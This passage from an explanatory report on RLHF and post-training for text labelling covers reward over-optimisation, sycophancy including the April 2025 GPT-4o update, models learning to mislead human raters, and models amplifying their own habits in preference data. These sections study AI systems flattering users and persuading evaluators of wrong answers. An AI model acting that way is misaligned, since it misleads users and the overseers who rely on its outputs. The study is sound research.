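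Sharpened confidence also makes the threshold hard to adjust. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer to a trivia question was correct, and looked up more information whenever the probability of "yes" was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after SFT. A moderator using the starting model would have little control over how much to send to review.

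The moderator can set the threshold for human review more safely from measured error rates than from the model's percentages. To measure them, the moderator can have people label a random sample of posts, including ones where the model is almost certain, and count the model's mistakes at each level of confidence. If 20 of 100 labels given with 95% confidence are wrong, posts at that level need review too. The moderator has to repeat the count after changing the model or prompt, because either change can shift the confidence without changing the accuracy.

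## What raters reward by mistake: length, hedging and agreement

RLHF can make a model overconfident even when the reward matches raters' preferences exactly, and other problems appear when the reward is wrong. The policy trains on the reward model's estimate of what raters would approve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two ways a bad answer can get a high score. The reward model may mispredict the raters' choices, or the raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, as when the robot hand in OpenAI's 2017 experiment seemed to grasp an object. Collecting more comparisons helps with the first problem but not the second, because the reward model just learns the raters' mistake more accurately.

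### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against one early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher-scoring summaries were worse. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, failed sooner. It matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback models.

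Human judgements are too expensive for tracing such curves precisely, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

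They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

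best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the size of the gain and b the strength of the downturn (b is unrelated to the KL penalty's β). Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score is 0.64 when picking the best of 4 answers and 0.90 with 16, and it peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero at about 55. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

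Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to be 1 point above average on the gold standard. Such noise halves the expected gain but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because the policy moves towards answers unlike those the reward model trained on, where its rules of thumb no longer hold.

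Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M itself fitted almost as well, but under either formula, each added comparison quickly comes to contribute less.

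In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. This is consistent with InstructGPT's poor ratings without the penalty, because a run of fixed length then moves further from the starting model. Switching to DPO doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.

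Repeating the whole procedure with fresh comparisons, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, should help more. Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds add b × d × ln k to the gold score if a and b stay the same from round to round. But their gold standard is correct by definition, so none of these results cover the raters' own mistakes.

### Length

If raters prefer informative answers, and those tend to be longer, the reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. The policy can then raise its reward by adding words that carry no information. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

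Length explains about a third of the advantage that Stiennon and colleagues' larger feedback model had over SFT. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found a stronger effect in three public preference datasets. Much of the rise in reward came from longer answers, and training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. In the experiments on DPO-like methods, correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

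A one-word label can't be padded, but moderators often ask for a reason as well. A rater who prefers the fuller explanation also rewards the label that comes with it, as could happen with the wrong sarcasm rating and its fluent explanation. If explaining why a post is abusive takes more words than explaining why it is harmless, a preference for length would make the model more likely to answer "abusive". I am predicting this from how the training works, and I know of no experiment that tests it.

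### Hedging

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer, even when the context made one answer clear. They suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to score those answers higher. The researchers did not test this by changing the instructions. Human feedback does not always produce hedging, since the reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave higher scores to plain statements.

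In a labelling task, a hedging model writes "it depends on the context" or chooses a middle category. When Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on tweets, most of its errors involved the label "neutral". Hedging learned in training could explain this, but so could a vague boundary between "neutral" and the other labels.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. To find out whether preference data encourages it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then predicted the raters' choices from these features:

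P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ is the logistic function. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

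No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but a low β magnifies even an effect this small. If agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Between two otherwise equal answers, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable one by e^(0.24/β), which is about 11 at β = 0.1 and more than 170,000 at β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT. Real training stops short of this optimum, and two answers rarely differ in only one respect.

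Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy, including flattering feedback on users' arguments, increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed with users' mistaken beliefs less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

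Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. They graded how much answers agreed with users in three preference datasets: Anthropic's, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

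| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data is therefore reasonable. This weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter, although a reward model trained on cases where the user was right could still learn to reward agreement in general. The Chatbot Arena figure for wrong moral claims is hard to justify in this way.

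Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled test of how a reward changes agreement. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, the variant of PPO, using a language model as the judge and not training on the human data. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one copy's judge followed a scoring guide that emphasised the value and another's followed a guide that emphasised its opposite. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained towards the value agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The team had picked values likely to show this effect. With 20 random values, the copy trained towards the value agreed inappropriately more often in some pairs and less often in others.

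### Persuading raters

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because it convinces them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages (QuALITY) and on programming problems (APPS). RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had trained them to mislead. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. People might have caught more errors with more time, but a rater ranking up to nine answers is unlikely to have longer.

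Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. These false answers were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

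A moderator who checks labels by reading the model's explanations can make the same mistakes as the raters. Judging the post before reading the explanation is safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

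The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click under answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. The candid answer wins by 0.35 to 0.24 if the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, but loses by 0.40 to 0.25 if it has 50%. Users are also rating responses to their own opinions or poems, whereas paid raters often judge answers to somebody else.

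According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the update's sycophancy. OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style but had not mentioned sycophancy, and some of them felt that the model was slightly "off". But the update did well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and OpenAI released it. These tests measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win, so they were poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

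Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT and has since left OpenAI, said this was the first time the company had added a reward from thumbs data. He thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is uncertain exactly how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy.

### When the prompt suggests a label

A labelling prompt can easily contain somebody's opinion, such as when a moderator pastes in a user's complaint along with the post or asks the model to check an annotator's label. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Llama 2's chat model, on questions with known answers. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". This lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4.

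Suppose a moderator uses a model to check annotators' labels on 1,000 posts, 100 of which are labelled wrongly. The model labels such posts correctly 80% of the time. If it labels them without seeing the annotators' labels, it will disagree with about 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If seeing a wrong label lowers its accuracy by 27 percentage points, it will catch only about 53, and the moderator will take the other 47 as confirmed. Asking the model "Are you sure?" is no better as a check, since Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged this way.

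Another of the team's experiments is closer to labelling than these tests of question answering. The assistants judged the same argument or poem more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. All five assistants were finished products, so the tests do not isolate the effect of RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often 14 newer models agreed inappropriately with a user, and found rates from 0.2% to 48%. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It therefore makes sense to label posts in a fresh session, with no user profile or stored memory.

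Post-training may also protect a model against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani then applied consistency training, which uses a model's own outputs to make it respond similarly to related prompts. The share of wrong answers confirmed rose by 19.8 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed by an average of −0.2 points for the instruction-tuned version.

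Africa and Mani credit RLHF with this protection, but the two versions differ in all their post-training, including SFT. The result also concerns only whether consistency training makes sycophancy worse, not how sycophantic the tuned model was beforehand. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to select the training answers, sycophancy increased, which fits the evidence that reward models can favour agreement.

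### Models that shape their own preference data

Raters usually compare answers written by the model being trained, so the model's habits influence its own training data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how this can amplify a habit that no rater likes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human raters.

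In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 0.1%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without the word. The comparisons did not include the reasons for its choices, and the reward model trained on them favoured the version with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. After PPO or DPO, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

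Human rankings of the answers produced the same kind of skew. The team also used best-of-n sampling to amplify sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation. Existing remedies either failed or made the answers worse. However, the researchers had deliberately linked bias to quality, and the amplification disappeared when they made biased and unbiased answers equally good. The experiment shows that RLHF can be exploited in this way, but not how often such links arise by accident.

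A labelling model could learn to favour one label without anybody intending it. If its explanations for "abusive" were clearer than its explanations for "not abusive", raters who rewarded clarity would also be rewarding the "abusive" label. Coyne's proposal to collect separate judgements for separate qualities would help, because raters could mark the label right or wrong before comparing the explanations.

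## After ChatGPT: direct preference training, AI feedback and checkable rewards

Much of the evidence so far comes from models trained roughly like InstructGPT. People ranked answers, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the policy against the reward model. Since then, developers have adopted DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. Language models now do much of the ranking, and programs check the answers to mathematics and coding problems. A finding about InstructGPT carries over to a newer model only if the newer model's training still includes what caused it.

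### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the highest-scoring policy. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(y) = β × ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × ln Z

where π₀ is the starting model and π* the best policy for that reward. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, and Z is the same for all answers to a prompt. If w is the answer the rater preferred and l the other one, Z cancels:

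P(w preferred to l) = σ( β × ln[ π*(w) / π₀(w) ] − β × ln[ π*(l) / π₀(l) ] )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy they were training, π, in place of π*, and used the same loss as for a reward model:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln[ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β × ln[ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

The policy now also serves as the reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

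Suppose the starting model answers the moderator's question about an abusive post with "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time, and a rater prefers "yes". Before the first update the policy equals the starting model, so both scores are zero, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The update follows

β × σ(score of l − score of w) × [ ∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l) ]

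where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The update therefore makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If it adds 0.1 to the logit of "yes" and subtracts 0.1 from that of "no", "yes" rises from 30% to 34%. The factor σ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

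If 60% of raters prefer "yes" and 40% prefer "no", the opposing updates balance at the same optimum as in standard RLHF. At β = 0.1, the model's probability of answering "yes" rises from 30% to 96%.

Another weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, because it depends only on how their probabilities have changed relative to each other. Suppose the labels "abusive", "rude" and "acceptable" start at 40%, 40% and 20%, and a rater prefers "abusive" to "rude". If "abusive" fell to 20% and "rude" to 4%, the loss would drop from 0.69 to 0.62, even though "acceptable", which no rater had compared with another label, had risen to 76%. With PPO, the policy would start generating "acceptable", and the reward model would score it.

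### How DPO compares with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

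Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, found a smaller difference in the same direction. When they trained with DPO and PPO on the same prompts, PPO's average benchmark score was slightly lower. They had not tuned the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work. Training time was a stronger argument for DPO, which took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two. In an earlier trial, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and PPO at most 55.5, both below the 55.7 of the SFT model they started from. Only a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length beat the starting model, and its score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings. Because settings changed the score that much, I would not read much into a gap of a point or two between the methods.

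Whatever their scores, DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often written by other models, while PPO learns from scored responses that the policy writes during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps reinforcement learning against a reward model for this reason.

Replacing PPO with DPO is no reason to expect a more even label distribution. Coyne points out that questions about whose judgement the raters express also apply to DPO, since it still learns from preferences. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, that side came to dominate the models' answers under SFT, RLHF and DPO alike.

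### A model as the rater

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of human raters to judge which answers were harmless. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from people's judgements. The new one learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons and harmlessness from 182,831 comparisons made by a model.

Constitutional AI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people or models had written to provoke harmful replies. The model then criticised its answer using one of 16 principles the researchers had written, called the "constitution", and revised it. It did this four times, and the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revisions.

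For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a base model with worked examples in its prompt, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the two letters and rescaled them to add up to one, as in the film-review example. They then trained a reward model on these probabilities and used reinforcement learning as before.

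Ranking answers is a labelling task, so a model's usual biases can affect the rankings. Suppose the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.7. If the reward model trains on that probability, its loss is lowest when it also predicts 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two answers' rewards. If 0.7 were rounded up to 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results without rounding, probably because the base model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

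Asking the feedback model to reason first made its choices more accurate but pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The team limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the log-odds gap at 0.41. Without the limit, training on the overconfident labels made the finished assistant's responses more extreme.

Crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on those labels, often refused to discuss anything controversial. The assistant trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive. But with too much training it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. Crowd workers judged it more harmless than the earlier assistant. However, the instructions for this test told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless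 answers, and the instructions used to collect the earlier assistant's training data had not.

A bias in one feedback model can do more damage than the same bias in one rater, because it affects every comparison. A low β can magnify it, just as it magnifies raters' slight preference for agreement. Swapping the order of the answers would remove a preference for the letter A, but not a preference for answers that call a post abusive. The biases found in finished models are a reason to check feedback models for bias.

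Lambert and colleagues compared five models as judges, three from OpenAI and two from Meta. The models trained on their choices averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on twelve benchmarks, so the choice of judge hardly affected those scores. But none of the benchmarks measures whether a model favours particular labels, and all five judges could favour the same ones.

### Rewards from a checker

Lambert and colleagues also introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, a correct answer gets a reward of 10 and any other answer gets 0.

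For example, the policy might be given the problem "A moderator reviews 12 posts an hour for 7 hours and removes a quarter of them. How many does she remove?" The policy writes out its working, and the program compares the last number with the stored answer, 21. The reward is 10 if they match and 0 if they don't, so a response with wrong working still gets 10 if it ends in 21, and a response with sound working gets 0 if a slip in the last line changes the answer.

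GRPO, the variant of PPO that many developers now use for this, compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

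To reward a model for judging whether a post is abusive, the program needs a stored answer, even if only 60% of annotators call the post abusive. If that answer is "yes", a policy that always says "yes" earns the full reward, and one that says "yes" 60% of the time earns 60% of it on average. RLVR therefore has no direct way to teach a model that several answers are defensible. Training on mathematics can still change how the model handles disagreement, because it uses the same parameters for both.

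The KL penalty does little here to limit how far training moves the model from its starting probabilities. With a reward of 10 and the β of 0.05 that Lambert and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^200, which is desirable for arithmetic.

RLVR brought modest gains, raising that model's score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6 and on following exact instructions from 81.1 to 82.4, but its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Adding a reward model's score to the checked reward made the results worse. Over-optimisation also persisted. Even a checker that is always right may test only part of what makes a model useful, and average scores across all the benchmarks usually dropped as the policy moved further from its starting point.

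### How developers combine the methods

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built Tülu 3. The family includes Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The table compares the smaller Olmo 3 models with InstructGPT.

| Model | SFT examples | Preference data | Who or what chose | Prompts for reinforcement learning | Source of reward |
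|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 12,725 | 33,207 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | Human raters | 31,144 | Reward model |
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 pairs | Mostly GPT-4o | 29,946 | Programs |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 pairs | A rule | 104,869 | Programs and a model judge |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 pairs | A rule and GPT-4.1 | 171,950 | Programs and a model judge |

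Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets have grown about 170-fold since InstructGPT, and these recipes no longer use human rankings. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one.

The rule for Olmo 3 is simpler. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. Nobody compared the two, so this is "preference" data in name only. DPO on the pairs raised an average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas further SFT on the large model's answers lowered it to 64.5. DPO reinforces any difference between the large model and the small one, including length. A fifth of the preferred answers were at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected ones, so for Olmo 3 Instruct the team limited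 the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. If the large model applies the label "abusive" more readily than the small one, DPO will reinforce that as well.

These mixtures include labelling tasks. FLAN, much of which is classification, supplied nearly 10% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts and about 4% of Olmo 3 Instruct's. Such examples may contribute more to a current model's labelling skill than preference training does.

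Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 mixes two kinds of reward. Programs check mathematics, code and exact instructions. A Qwen3 model scores general chat answers between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. General chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts for Think and 29% for Instruct, and on those prompts the reward still depends on a model's preferences, as it did with a reward model. The team also dropped the KL penalty, which they call common practice, and saw no instability or over-optimisation as a result. The earlier calculations with β therefore don't describe this stage, where only the limits on each update and the length of training restrict how far the policy can move from its starting point.

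Scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model show what each stage changed. The last column comes from a run that the team extended from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Extended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
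| PopQA (facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but the extended run erased that gain while nearly doubling the score for following exact instructions. The chat score of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model also fell during reinforcement learning, from 69.7 to 59.8, though that of the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose slightly. A later stage can therefore undo the effects of preference training, so the last stage deserves at least as much attention as the preference stage. None of these tests involves labelling texts. Scores on MMLU, the test closest in form to labelling, barely changed.

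The earlier measurements from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* were made on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. SFT for Instruct started from the SFT version of Think, so Instruct's loss of variety "after SFT" reflects two rounds of imitation and more than 4 million examples.

Other recipes differ in how much of the 2022 method they keep. *Rufus-Air* includes an RLHF stage that uses the prompts from Anthropic's human preference data but not the human choices. Every reward comes from an existing open reward model, minus a penalty for length. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists 5.27 million SFT examples, followed by separate reinforcement learning for code, instructions, mathematics and agent tasks, with between 8,500 and 35,500 prompts each. A final stage combines the specialist models. The paper's table of stages includes no preference training, but the SFT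 answers in mathematics and code came from other companies' models, so training on them could pass on those models' habits.

### What OpenAI discloses about ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes much less. Its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes SFT on answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's Model Spec and liked by users. The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that the training data includes material from users and human trainers, and that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

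The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what somebody wants. For a moderator, this implies that a definition of abuse in the prompt should override the model's own. Because the Spec describes intended behaviour, testing is needed to find out whether a model follows the moderator's definition.

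None of these documents states how many human comparisons went into training a current model, who made them, or how much of the reward came from people, model judges and programs. They also don't give a value for β or state whether training still uses a KL penalty. Outsiders can measure how ChatGPT labels a set of posts, but they cannot trace a lean in those labels to human raters.

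## Where people disagree: label distributions and labelling standards

Suppose 100 annotators read a post and 60 of them call it hateful. A model that always answers "hateful" is 100% accurate on this post when scored against the majority label. But its label distribution is 100% to 0% and the annotators' is 60% to 40%, so the two differ by 0.4 on each label.

How much the 0.4 matters depends on why the annotators disagreed. If 40 of them misread the instructions, the model should ignore their labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that most disagreement is legitimate and worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* means "end in itself"). They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most large preference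 datasets still keep one label per comparison.

A moderator might want a model to estimate what share of people would give a post each label, or to label the post according to a written policy, regardless of what most people think. Post-training can affect how well the model does either task.

### Measuring a split

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use two measures. Let p be the share of annotators who call a post hateful and q the share that the model predicts. The variance of the annotators' labels is

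p × (1 − p)

which is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. A 60:40 split has a variance of 0.24. The first measure is the correlation, across all the posts in a dataset, between this variance and the model's own, q × (1 − q). It is high if the model is less certain about the posts that divide people. The second measure is the average distance between the two shares:

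distance = (1 / N) × Σ | p − q |

where N is the number of posts.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Take three posts that 60%, 90% and 20% of annotators call hateful. A model that predicts 40%, 10% and 80% has the same three variances as the annotators, so its correlation is 1, but it favours the minority's label on every post and its average distance is 0.53. A model that always gives the majority's label predicts 100%, 100% and 0%. Its average distance is 0.23, but its variance is zero for every post, so a moderator can't use it to find the posts annotators disagree about.

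If the majority's label counts as correct, a model that always gives that label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even on posts where 40% of people would choose a different label.

### Opinion surveys

Early evidence that human feedback distorts how a model's answers are split came from opinion surveys, where nobody expects a single right answer. Shapira and colleagues report that RLHF narrowed the range of opinions and moved them towards those of specific groups, citing *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). They also cite Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), who found that aligned models were far worse than base models at predicting survey answers when the prompt contained no examples.

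Sorensen and colleagues measured the gap on seven datasets, using the base and tuned versions of three open models. They described the setting to each model and asked it the question, then rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they summed to 1 and compared them with the real shares. The table gives some results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a measure related to KL divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The last column gives results for Spectrum Tuning, which is explained in the section on remedies.

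| Dataset | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (two options) | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Opinion surveys (up to six options) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Political questions (seven options) | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Books (four options) | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |

The tuned version was further from the real distribution than the base model in 20 of the 21 comparisons across the three models. The exception was a made-up task about random draws. But the base models put only about half of their probability on permitted answers, and the rescaled figures don't show this. The tuned versions had gone through all of post-training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from RLHF and how much from SFT.

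### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning might help a model predict disagreement by letting it consider how different people would read a post. Ni and colleagues tested this on posts labelled for hate speech, pairs of chatbot answers labelled for helpfulness, and comments labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Their prompts included the annotators' guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

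They compared chat models (which they call RLHF models) that answered directly, the same chat models told to reason step by step, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family (which they call RLVR models). The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model with and without worked examples, and got the predicted share either by asking the model for it or by sampling ten labels, for a total of 60 setups.

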